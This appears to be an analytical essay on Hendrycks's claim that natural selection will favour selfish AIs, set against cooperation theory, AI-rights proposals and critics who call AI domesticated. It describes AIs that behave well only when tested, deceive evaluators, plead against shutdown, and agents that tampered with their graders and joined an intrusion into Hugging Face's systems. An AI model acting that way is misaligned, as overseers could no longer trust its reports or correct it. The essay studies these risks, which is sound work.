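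Indirect reciprocity has the same thresholds as direct reciprocity, with *q* in place of *w*. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, so a defector profits only from partners who don't know its reputation. *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2020) concludes that Nowak's five rules contain only four distinct ways of easing the dilemma, because direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff table.

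The other three mechanisms are stronger when their conditions hold, since cooperating is then better whatever the partner does. When *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, kin selection requires a relatedness above 0.2, so it favours cooperation between siblings (one-half) but not between cousins (one-eighth). In the network model, individuals interact only with their neighbours, and cooperators survive in clusters where they help one another. With the same values of *b* and *c*, this works if each individual has four neighbours, but not if each has six.

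In the group model, defectors multiply faster than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. Whenever a group splits, another group dies out. With 20 groups, cooperation can spread if each has fewer than 80 members. This result assumes weak selection, many groups and rare splitting. Migration raises the required ratio of benefit to cost, and Nowak accounts for this by adding the average number of migrants a group accepts over its lifetime. With 20 groups of up to 40 members, cooperation can spread only if that average is below two.

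Hendrycks leaves out network reciprocity and adds institutions, such as governments, that reward cooperation and punish defection. Network reciprocity might do little to sustain cooperation among AI agents that can contact one another freely. If an agent dealt equally often with a thousand others, the benefit of its help would have to be more than a thousand times what the agent gave up to provide it for network reciprocity to favor cooperation.

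Institutions are a different kind of explanation because someone has to build and fund them. Nowak thought it unclear whether punishment alone could make cooperation evolve, since every evolutionary model of punishment until then also relied on another mechanism, such as reputation or group selection. An institution can make cooperation worthwhile for the agents under it, but the agents who run it also need a reason to do their part.

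### Trading partners and reputations

Hendrycks welcomes cooperation between AI developers. He cites OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI with general human abilities before OpenAI does. He is more doubtful about making AIs cooperative, because each mechanism that promotes cooperation could also work against people.

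Hendrycks uses trade between people as an example of direct reciprocity. If Alice makes wine and Bob makes cheese, both gain from trading, and each has a reason not to harm the other. AIs that met often could share resources in the same way. But a person might take hours to return a favour that another AI could return in seconds, so Hendrycks expects AIs to prefer one another as partners.

Nowak's condition depends on the chance of another meeting and not on the wait, so a slow partner doesn't break it. An AI that gives up 1 to gain 5 from a person would still benefit even if it also traded with faster AIs. The preference for AIs becomes a problem for people if an AI has to choose between helping a person and helping another AI. Suppose that helping a person uses computing time with which the AI could have gained 6 from another AI. The AI then gives up 7 in total to gain 5, and no chance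 of another meeting can make up for the loss. Speed would also matter if developers often replaced an AI before people could return its favours.

Hendrycks also worries that direct reciprocity might lead AIs to cooperate with some people at the expense of the rest. In his scenario, autonomous AIs cause a catastrophe, and governments agree to restrict all such systems. Powerful AIs then offer rewards to any state that shelters them. Each state that accepts makes the AIs more likely to win, which gives the next state more reason to join them.

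This scenario is a collective action problem among states, and it assumes the opposite of the argument about slow partners. AIs would reward a state only if it had something they wanted, such as protection or access to resources. Both worries could come true at different times, since AIs could make deals while they still need people and ignore them later. But an argument that people have nothing to offer can't also support the fear that AIs will buy them off.

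Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, as when customers choose a restaurant by its online reviews. AIs could score one another's behaviour and help those with good scores. Hendrycks fears that AIs could exploit people's concern for their reputations by threatening to reveal private information. AIs might also cultivate a reputation for ruthlessness, so that nobody dares to resist them.

Neither danger follows from the rule for *q*. In Nowak's model, the worst an agent can do is withhold help. Hendrycks's concern is reasonable, but it rests on the earlier argument about extortion, not on the evolution of cooperation.

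Reputation could even protect people who can't repay a favour. An AI might help such a person because other AIs were watching and would treat it better afterwards. This protection depends on what Nowak calls the assessment norm, the rule observers use to judge what they see. If AIs counted only helping other AIs as good, neglecting people would not harm an AI's reputation. The condition *q* > *c*/*b* doesn't determine which norm they would adopt.

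### Copies and rival groups

People favour their relatives, for instance by leaving them property. AIs might similarly share computing power with their back-ups and variants. Hendrycks fears a form of nepotism in which AIs help similar AIs and neglect people, much as an executive might hire an unqualified son.

This warning follows from its formula more directly than Hendrycks's others do. If relatedness between exact copies is 1, a copy should help another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. If relatedness between an AI and a person is 0, kin selection never favours helping the person. Hendrycks states the rule backwards in his 2023 paper, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, but his conclusion about people still follows from the correct version.

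But a relatedness of zero gives an AI no reason to harm people either. People would suffer only if AIs took resources from them to help copies of themselves, or if AIs had no other reason to cooperate with them. Unrelated people often have such reasons, as when they trade. Which AIs would count as kin is also unclear. Nowak notes that the theory extends beyond family to any correlation between the traits of those who interact. Whether two AIs count as kin might therefore depend on whether their training gave them similar habits of helping, rather than on whether they share an architecture or come from the same company.

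Hendrycks illustrates group selection with the example of soldiers in battle. Within an army, cowards are more likely to survive than their braver comrades, but an army of brave soldiers is more likely to beat an army of cowards. Similarly, if AIs ran most companies, the companies whose AIs worked well together could drive out the others. Hendrycks warns that loyalty within a group often comes with cruelty to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees, and that AIs may see people as outsiders.

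Groups never interact in Nowak's model, so it contains no such hostility. Cooperative groups succeed only by growing and splitting faster. Hostility needs further assumptions, such as that groups can gain by attacking each other. The model also doesn't specify who belongs to a group. A company of people and AIs could outcompete its rivals because its AIs cooperated well with its staff. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks replies that mixed groups would lose to groups made up only of AIs unless people added something of value.

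### Institutions and the AI Leviathan

Hendrycks illustrates institutions with a game from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which two neighbours choose between peace and attack. A Leviathan, an authority strong enough to restrain both, fines a successful attacker 15 and fines each side 200 if they go to war. The table shows one side's payoffs, excluding any profits from trade.

| | Neighbour stays peaceful | Neighbour attacks |
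|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | 5 | −100 |
| **Attack, without a Leviathan** | 10 | −50 |
| **Attack, with a Leviathan** | −5 | −250 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy without a Leviathan, while staying peaceful is dominant with one. In the textbook's table for neighbours without a Leviathan, Hendrycks adds 100 to the value of peace to represent the profits of trade. Peace is then worth 105 and victory only 10, so trade alone turns the game into a stag hunt, in which neither side would attack a peaceful neighbour.

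Hendrycks proposes an AI Leviathan, a coalition of many AIs that, with people's help, would stop any AI that tries to seize power. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups kept would-be tyrants in check by uniting against them. Weapons made this easier because they allowed a weak person to defeat a strong one. Hendrycks considers such a coalition the best defence against an AI that is already malicious, since laws are of little use if nobody can enforce them.

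A coalition can restrain one member only if the others together are stronger than that member. Among ten equally powerful AIs, nine could easily restrain the tenth, but they could not if it held more than half of the total power. Hendrycks points out that power and wealth are often very unequal. Like human institutions, the coalition could suffer from corruption and free riding, or its members could collude against people. Hendrycks still thinks a group of AIs with different goals may be less risky than one very powerful AI.

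Kin selection suggests that a coalition of AIs would be less likely to collude if its members came from several developers. Copies of one model would each have a reason to protect the others, and they would probably share the same faults. However, developers who imitate one another could produce AIs that are more alike than they seem.

Hendrycks also insists that the Leviathan must depend on people, or it could become the threat it was meant to prevent. He compares this to the relationship between corals and the algae that live in them. The coral provides shelter and raw materials, and the algae may pass on as much as 90 percent of the organic matter they make. But he admits that people may have little to offer advanced AIs. He suggests designing AIs so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well, though he expects them to eventually evolve a way around this.

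The Leviathan is supposed to protect people when they can no longer control powerful AIs by themselves, but it is safe only if they can still control the Leviathan. It would be most useful if people set it up early, while they could still inspect and replace its members.

### Morality and reason

The 2023 paper also considers whether intelligent AIs might become altruistic by reasoning about morality. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to strangers and other nations, and AIs might do the same. Hendrycks replies that people could rely on this only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and AIs act on what they discover.

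He thinks the second could fail under several well-known moral theories. An AI maximizing total happiness might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. An AI that followed Kant's ethics would refuse to kill people or lie to them, but might do little to make their lives go well. An AI that followed a theory based on a fair social contract could leave people out of the contract, as people leave out cows.

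Even if each of the three conditions were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three holding would be only about 51 percent. That is a good reason not to rely only on moral progress. Moral reasoning could still make AIs safer in some cases without guaranteeing safety in all of them. The three conditions also concern AIs that work out morality for themselves, whereas developers can train AIs to follow particular moral rules.

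The textbook includes a theory that human morality developed as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. In this theory, kin selection led to family duties, direct reciprocity to gratitude and revenge, and the need to settle disputes to ideas of fairness and property. If AI morality developed in the same way, it might cover only the partners AIs needed, and so offer people little protection once AIs stopped needing them.

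### Whether people have anything to offer

Several of these failures depend on people having little to offer AIs. If that is true, the formulas for reciprocity exclude people. Suppose helping a person costs an AI 1 and the person can return only 0.5. Then *c*/*b* is 2, which neither *w* nor *q* can exceed because both are probabilities. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens, since people gain so little from it.

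Nowak measures benefits in fitness, however, so people can offer AIs more than their labour. As long as people decide which AIs to copy and run, they can keep the ones that help, which makes helpfulness increase an AI's fitness. A person who can do nothing useful for an AI directly may still control the computer it runs on. The premise therefore holds only if people have lost this control and machines also work better than they do.

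People can also change the payoffs by law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law pushes people and advanced AIs towards conflict. Because an AI is its owner's property, the owner may delete it or take anything it earns. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to shut it down first.

Their model is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. A right not to be deleted might persuade AIs to obey, but only under some payoffs. People could give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to treat AIs better, and AIs would then prefer obeying to fighting. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999, AIs would still need more than 1,000 to obey, and giving them that would leave people with less than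 the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power it could use as it liked. If each exchange earns each side 3, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

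Trade makes peace possible in this model but does not guarantee it. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better to attack and get 1,000 than to trade and get nothing. Peace also requires that trade be very likely to continue. If trade had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending after each exchange, each side could expect only 3,000 in total, and attacking a peaceful partner would yield more. With these payoffs, the chance must be below 6 in 10,000 for trade to be the better choice. The figures are only illustrative, and if each exchange were worth more, peace would be possible with a higher chance of trade ending.

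The argument also depends on people continuing to have something to sell. They now own the computers, but AIs could buy these over time. After that, human labour would have to be worth something to AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could be, even if AIs were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and is better at tax returns than her accountant, Betty, who charges $300 to prepare one. If a return would take Alice half an hour, doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she gains by paying Betty.

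Comparative advantage does not ensure that people would earn enough to live on, since AI-run businesses might still outbid them for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. An AI could also lose more by dealing with a slow partner than it gained from the trade. Salib and Goldstein concede that if human labour loses its value, these legal rights will no longer protect people, and AIs will again do best by seizing people's resources.

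Hendrycks's 2023 paper recommends the opposite, withholding rights from AIs for the next several decades so that people can keep influencing which AIs spread. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would weaken that influence, because people would no longer control the computing power that AIs bought. But withholding rights would leave in place the incentives that lead people and AIs to attack each other in Salib and Goldstein's model.

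## The argument that natural selection will favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks wants people to keep their influence over which AIs spread because he expects them to lose it by default. The reasoning in his 2023 paper comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AIs vary, later AIs resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition among companies and states weakens people's control over which AIs spread.
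3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks accepts that some developers may build altruistic AIs, but he expects others to build less altruistic AIs that outcompete the altruistic ones. His argument doesn't require anyone to want a selfish AI or to make a mistake in training one.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. AIs will vary because companies, armies and private users want AIs suited to their own needs. Later AIs will resemble earlier ones because developers reuse successful designs and data, even when they train a model from scratch. People will also adopt some AIs more than others. But developers can make a trait rarer by correcting it, even if it makes an AI fitter, so the argument depends mostly on the other two premises.

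Hendrycks also expects AI evolution to be fast, because AIs that edit their own code could change hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But selection can't work faster than results come in. An AI might rewrite itself in a second, but a company could need months to learn whether one sales strategy earns more than another.

### How competition could weaken human control

In Hendrycks's scenario, people give up control gradually and for sensible reasons. At first a company checks everything its AI does. After months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as asking for a new marketing campaign based on past successes. The company gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out these instructions. A company that refuses to give up this control loses business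 to its rivals.

War could create stronger pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, but are certain to lose the war without them. If the weapons would otherwise prevent defeat, using them makes sense to these commanders unless losing control would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war.

Hendrycks also sees the pattern in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and large language models gained abilities that their developers had not predicted. At each step, developers accepted knowing less about how their systems worked in return for better performance. This history is good evidence that performance can matter more to developers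 than transparency, but weaker evidence that people are losing control over which AIs spread, because people chose each new kind of system for what it could do.

The textbook applies the premise to AI developers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 because it needed money. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which then also developed commercial products. Hendrycks calls this evolutionary pressure but notes that no company had to fail for it to happen. The researchers changed course because they foresaw what would happen if they fell behind. Unlike the trees in the Rockefeller forest, they could change course again if a law or an agreement changed what they expected.

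### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks gives the lancet liver fluke as one example of selfishness without selfish intent. This parasite infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant. The fluke, which then lives in the animal's liver, spreads its genes by getting the ant killed.

His main example for AI concerns the rules that companies give their agents. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law. A less careful one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law", or allows it to risk a fine smaller than the profit. Hendrycks argues that the second agent will generally do better because it has the extra option of breaking the law when that is more advantageous than obeying it.

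Suppose two such agents each do 100 jobs and earn 1 on each. On five of the jobs, breaking the law would bring in an extra 4, with a 10 percent chance of a fine of 20. The fine costs 2 on average, so each crime gains 2 on average. The agent willing to break the law ends with an average of 110, and the law-abiding agent with 100. If regulators caught more than one crime in five, crime would lose money on average, and a well-informed agent would obey the law even if it was willing to break it. The selfish agent's advantage therefore depends on how well people enforce the law.

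Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly enough to cover an AI that does a job so cheaply that people lose theirs, one that pleads with users not to turn it off, and one that helps to build more capable AIs that people find harder to understand. This breadth makes the third premise easier to defend but the conclusion less alarming, since a spreadsheet that replaced bookkeepers would also count as selfish. The catastrophe that Hendrycks fears would require selection to favour a narrower kind of selfishness, in which AIs deceive their overseers or resist shutdown.

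He gives two reasons to expect this. If one AI is easy to switch off and another is built into a company's daily operations, the company is more likely to switch off the first. People also reward answers they believe to be right, so an AI that knows more than they do may spread by telling them what they expect to hear.

But Hendrycks concedes that selfishness in his sense does not always mean preserving oneself or seeking power. An agent that gives up resources to create similar agents, or sacrifices itself to save them, may spread more of its information than one that keeps its resources and survives. Showing that AIs will be selfish therefore doesn't establish which dangerous traits they will have.

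### Conflict inside a system

Whether an act is selfish also depends on whether it is judged at the level of the individual or the gene. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but the sting helps its genes to spread by protecting relatives that share many of them. The textbook extends this reasoning to other kinds of information, an approach it calls the "information's eye view". For AIs, the information includes code that developers copy, features that rivals imitate, and habits that new models pick up from training data produced by older ones.

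Sometimes one part of a system spreads at the expense of the rest. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own DNA, which only mothers pass on. A mitochondrial gene that leads its carriers to have more daughters can therefore spread, even if the resulting shortage of males harms the carriers' other genes.

Hendrycks calls the general problem intrasystem goal conflict, in which the interests of a system's parts clash and distort what the whole system does. Gut bacteria that normally help their host can make it ill if antibiotics kill their competitors and let them multiply. In 2010, one part of the US government urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. The textbook adds the example of OpenAI's board trying to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. An AI system could have the same problem even if its developers specified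 its goal correctly and it understood them. It might divide the work among other agents, which could then replace the original goal with their own.

These examples have different causes. Gut bacteria compete and multiply, so natural selection acts on them. The cheese campaigns and the dispute at OpenAI happened because people had different duties or opinions, and neither required anything to multiply. Similarly, selection can't favour an AI subagent that a lead agent creates for one task and then deletes, because the subagent leaves no copies, though it may still do the task badly. If the lead agent keeps reusing whichever subagents report the most success, selection begins, and it may favour those that exaggerate their success.

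### Remedies and their limits

Developers can reward AIs for good behaviour during training, but they often end up rewarding something slightly different. Hendrycks describes an AI trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. It circled the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course.

To keep an AI from pursuing one goal to an extreme, he suggests a simulated "moral parliament". Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do. If utilitarianism had 40 percent of the delegates, and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics had 30 percent each, no group of delegates could decide alone. Utilitarian delegates who wanted to replace people with more efficient digital minds would need votes from another group.

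Training of this kind cannot remove behaviour that an AI hides. Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road, and an AI might similarly behave well only while developers are testing it. Hendrycks points out that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught.

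Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the AI. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions even when nobody is watching. Another is inspecting the AI's internal workings, perhaps with other AIs. But the AI's neural networks may be too complex to understand, and a check on honesty would miss an AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe. He takes this worry from the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better.

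Hendrycks wants institutions to constrain AIs, including the AI Leviathan, treaties, and regulation like that of aviation. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years, but many of the rules came after fatal crashes. He wants rules for AI in place before there is a disaster.

Hendrycks admits that all these remedies have flaws, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If each of three safeguards missed a fifth of dangerous AIs, and their failures were independent, fewer than 1 percent would get past all three. Independence is doubtful, though, because an AI that can fool one safeguard may be able to fool the others.

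He also urges companies and states to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. The textbook suggests doing this either by making competition less intense or by changing which AIs succeed so that the ones that spread are those that faithfully help people. It describes the first approach as letting the environment shape fitness more than natural selection does. This is confusing, because fitness always depends on the environment, and both proposals would change the environment in which AIs spread.

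### Whether people would choose selfish AIs

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper in an April 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and asked why such an extreme conclusion rested on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models.

Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, as they already did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to allow for some users wanting a ruthless AI, but he doubts that most would, since most employers don't look for ruthless staff. This objection challenges the second premise, because it implies that people will keep deciding which AIs spread.

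People could also use contracts that reward an AI for serving their interests. In economic theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk can bear the full consequences of its work, so it has every reason to do the work well. An agent that dislikes risk will do less than people would like, but often still a fair amount. If it did nothing, people might stop investing in it, and it would stop spreading. Such contracts would be easier to write if AIs could own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose.

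The best reply, in an appendix to Hendrycks's paper, is that people under competitive pressure don't select the AIs they would ideally want. A company chooses whatever keeps it competitive, and if it insists on an unselfish AI, it may lose to a rival that doesn't. A company that depends on an AI may also be unable to replace it. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in distinguishing human choice from natural selection, and writes that on this view nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

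This reply works best when the harm falls on outsiders. A company might well prefer an agent that cheats its competitors or the public, but competition gives it a reason to avoid one that cheats the company itself. The danger to an AI's owner therefore depends on the owner failing to notice deception, or relying on the AI so much that it is hard to replace.

The reply also weakens the second premise. If every choice made under competition counts as natural selection, natural selection could dominate AI development even while people fully controlled which AIs they used. To show that people will lose control, Hendrycks needs the further claim that competition leaves them no acceptable alternative.

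### AIs that spread because they care

Another objection is that "selfish" has two meanings. In evolutionary theory, the word describes how behaviour affects the spread of genes or other information, while in ordinary speech it describes a lack of concern for others. Behaviour can be selfish in one sense but not the other.

| | Concerned for the other's welfare | Not concerned for the other's welfare |
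|---|---|---|
| **Spreads its own information** | A parent who feeds a child out of love | A fluke that steers an ant |
| **Gives up spreading its own information to help another's** | A volunteer who raises orphans instead of having children | A childminder who works only for the money and is too busy to have children |

Hendrycks's argument is about selfishness in the evolutionary sense, but his conclusion is partly about AIs' motives. He writes that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", which doesn't follow. If people prefer to copy AIs that care about them, then caring helps an AI to spread. Such an AI could be selfish in the evolutionary sense, at the expense of rival AIs, and still be good for people. This objection doesn't dispute the third premise in its evolutionary sense, but denies that it shows what AIs will care about.

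Hendrycks recognizes the distinction, since he says in the appendix that an altruist in his sense need not care about anyone's welfare. His best answer is that an AI could spread just as well by only appearing to care. It would act like a caring AI while people were watching and do whatever benefited it most when they weren't, like the agent with orders not to get caught.

One response is that pretending to care takes foresight and an understanding of the situation, so developers could remove uncaring AIs before they learned to pretend. But deception doesn't always require these abilities. In his lecture slides, Hendrycks distinguishes deliberate lies from behaviour learned by trial and error and from fixed traits such as camouflage. If users kept the AIs that sounded most caring, AIs could come to sound caring without any plan to mislead.

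Caring about people could also put an AI at a disadvantage. Suppose one line of AIs doubles every generation, while another uses a tenth of its resources to help people and grows by a factor of only 1.8. The first would outnumber the second by nearly three to one after 10 generations, and by almost 200 to one after 50. A caring AI could avoid this by putting all its resources into copying itself until the competition was over, and helping people afterwards. It might even deceive its developers to stop an uncaring AI from seizing power. But while the competition lasted, people would have trouble telling it apart from the AIs they feared.

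### What later models add

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a model close to the one Cowen had asked for. Each copy of an AI either spends a share of its resources, *c*, on helping people or spends everything on replicating. People reward a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The reward, *B*, is a share of what a copy normally produces. Selection favours AIs that always help if

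(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

If helping uses 10 percent of an AI's resources, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough when *s* is 90 percent, but the reward has to be 50 percent when *s* is 60 percent. If people reward helpful and unhelpful AIs equally often, no reward is large enough. It is not enough for AIs to make people richer, because people might spend the extra wealth on both kinds alike.

Helping can benefit an AI even without such rewards. For example, a flaw in shared code could disable many copies of an AI at once, and people might repair the helpful ones first, which would make helping a form of insurance. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formula to a case where such a failure has a 2 percent chance of occurring in each AI generation, helping otherwise puts an AI at a 10 percent disadvantage, and people offer repairs but no other reward.

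| Chance that people repair a helpful copy (*s*) | AI's own ability to recover, relative to people's ability to restore it | Share of copies that selection makes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | None | 20% |
| **95%** | None | 15% |
| **90%** | None | 8% |
| **85%** | None | 0% |
| **100%** | One-tenth | 10% |
| **100%** | One-quarter | 0% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but they show where Cowen and Hendrycks disagree. Cowen's optimism depends on people recognizing helpful AIs and on AIs continuing to need people. Hendrycks expects neither condition to hold. In this example, helpfulness disappears well before AIs can recover as effectively alone as with human help.

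Recognizing helpful AIs also takes effort, and everyone may share the benefit. In the model, if the benefit is entirely shared, people who make the effort have fewer descendants than those who don't, until eventually nobody makes the effort. That would take many human generations, so it isn't a realistic forecast, but a company deciding whether to pay for careful testing has the same reason to free ride.

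In other models, people's judgements also determine which AIs spread. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), rewards from users determine which copies of an agent multiply. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), AIs with high test scores attract more users and so leave more descendants. One proposed extension would allow AIs to improve their test scores without improving their values.

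Harris shows how that could happen with a model in which an AI's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two evolve independently, and his conditions for fitness to approach its highest level hold, selection pushes both contributions to their maximum. An AI that pleases people could therefore be both very useful and very deceptive. The result assumes that deception adds more to fitness than honesty does. If evaluators caught deception often enough to reverse this, selection in the same model would favour honesty.

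Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. This works better for capabilities than for values, because developers have no comparable test of whether an AI cares about people.

Automatic grading isn't safe from manipulation either. Lo and Zhao cite an OpenAI evaluation from 2026 in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Harsher penalties might not solve the problem, because in Lo and Zhao's model a very strong penalty can make hiding unhelpful behaviour more rewarding than giving it up, while a weak one doesn't deter it. Even when control makes AIs helpful, their helpfulness fades after people lift the restrictions, unless people keep rewarding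 it.

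## The objection that AIs are bred, not wild

If drives for survival and dominance come from evolution, a machine designed by engineers might have none. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), four years before Hendrycks's paper. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors, whose cleverest members could win status and leave more offspring. AI has no such history, so its "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it".

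Hendrycks denies the premise because he thinks AIs are already evolving. Language models also learned from text written by people, who did evolve. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), says this is why they sometimes produce deceptive text, though he considers it imitation, not a sign of real drives.

Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept in *Philosophical Studies* that AIs meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that this gives good reason to expect selfish AIs. Their argument doesn't rely on LeCun's premise. Friederich was initially much more worried about AI than Boudry. According to Boudry's summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Friederich ended up less worried about evolution, though still worried about other dangers, while Boudry came to take evolution more seriously.

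### Evolution with foresight

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AIs evolve. That definition doesn't specify who or what does the selecting, so it covers both wild wolves and spaniels bred by people. But his examples of selfishness, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs, come from blind selection in the wild.

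Boudry and Friederich then ask how Darwinian the evolution of AI is, using Godfrey-Smith's scale from marginal to paradigm cases. Mutations in animals and plants are mostly small and undirected, and occur at most about once for every ten billion base pairs of DNA copied. Engineers can replace large parts of an AI at once and partly predict the result. Developers also borrow from their rivals, so lines of descent become tangled instead of branching like a family tree. Most importantly, people with foresight influence both which variants arise and which survive. Boudry and Friederich consider the influence on survival more important, because a breeder can select for a chosen trait even when the mutations are random.

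Borrowing matters less than they suggest. They acknowledge that bacteria also exchange genes, and antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. If one company finds a trick that keeps users online, its rivals can copy it within weeks, so the trick spreads faster than it would if each company could build only on its own earlier products. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which AI is winning, but we can still tell which features are spreading.

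Foresight is a better reason for doubt, but it protects people only if those who have it want what is good for people. Boudry and Friederich observe that blind selection has become less important as human intelligence has grown, and that people and their livestock now make up over 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. They expect superintelligent AIs to plan their own evolution. But a more intelligent species can direct another's evolution for its own ends, as farmers have done by breeding cattle and pigs mainly for milk and meat rather than for the animals' welfare. Boudry and Friederich agree that people should take the danger of self-improving AIs seriously, though they don't count such self-improvement as natural selection.

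### Who controls reproduction

Their test of domestication is who decides which individuals reproduce. Animals that regain this power from people have gone feral. The table applies the test to the main cases in *The Selfish Machine*.

| Population | Who controls reproduction | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| **Most pet dogs** | Breeders | Meekness and obedience |
| **Fighting dogs** | Breeders | Aggression |
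| **House cats** | Mostly the cats | Success in surviving and mating |
| **Commercial AI** | Developers | What customers and regulators want |
| **Military AI** | Armed forces | Effectiveness against an enemy |
| **AI that copies itself unsupervised** | The AIs | Success in making more copies |

A dog that attacks a person usually loses its life or its chance to breed, so aggression lowers its fitness. But breeders select fighting dogs for aggression, so the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because if an army kept selecting the most lethal AIs, those AIs would be domesticated too.

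Some critics consider today's AIs domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Most buyers and regulators want AIs that are helpful and harmless, so a selfish AI should spread less. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, describing AI as the opposite of selfish because selection makes it submissive and even sycophantic.

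Boudry and Friederich also think that talk of selfish information explains little when people do the selecting. It is simpler to say that breeders like floppy ears than that a cocker spaniel's genes use floppy ears to manipulate breeders. The simpler explanation is enough for spaniels because their charm does their owners little harm. Hendrycks gives a more worrying example, an AI that imitates a dead relative and whose users might be outraged at any plan to delete it. If the AI turned out to be dangerous, their affection would make it harder to withdraw. Saying only that people chose the AI because they liked it would be true, but would leave out this risk.

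The test also gives little information about where new variants come from. In Harris's model, people decide which AI designs to run, but existing AIs propose the designs. A dog breeder can likewise choose only among the puppies that are born. If every design shared a flaw that people couldn't detect, people might fail to remove it even if they controlled reproduction completely.

Control over copying also doesn't guarantee control over behaviour. Lo and Zhao report that in the OpenAI evaluation where agents tampered with their grading system, about 700 of them also took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had chosen which models to build and run, so the agents could pass the test of domestication and still do something their developers didn't want.

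### Whether breeders can see what they select

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters". He was contrasting breeders with nature, which can act on every internal organ. The remark also applies to people who buy AI. They can reward docility only when they see it, and some AIs may only appear docile.

Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands how people will judge it and hides its selfishness. They reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which the argument is supposed to explain. Natural selection could produce that selfishness only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

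In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks does suggest how it might happen: in a large population, a few AIs may be able to hide bad behaviour, and people will be less likely to switch those off, so the ability will spread. This isn't circular, because selection needs only a few AIs that happen to differ from the rest, whatever caused the first of them to appear.

Hidden selfishness would not necessarily spread far. Suppose that of 1,000 AIs, 900 are docile, 90 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish only when nobody is watching. If developers remove every openly selfish AI, the share of secretly selfish ones rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. To spread further, they would have to be copied more often than the docile AIs. If secretly cutting corners led to 5 percent more copies of them in each generation, their share would reach about 11 percent after 50 generations and 59 percent after 100. But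 developers could stop the rise by finding and removing one in twenty of them in every generation.

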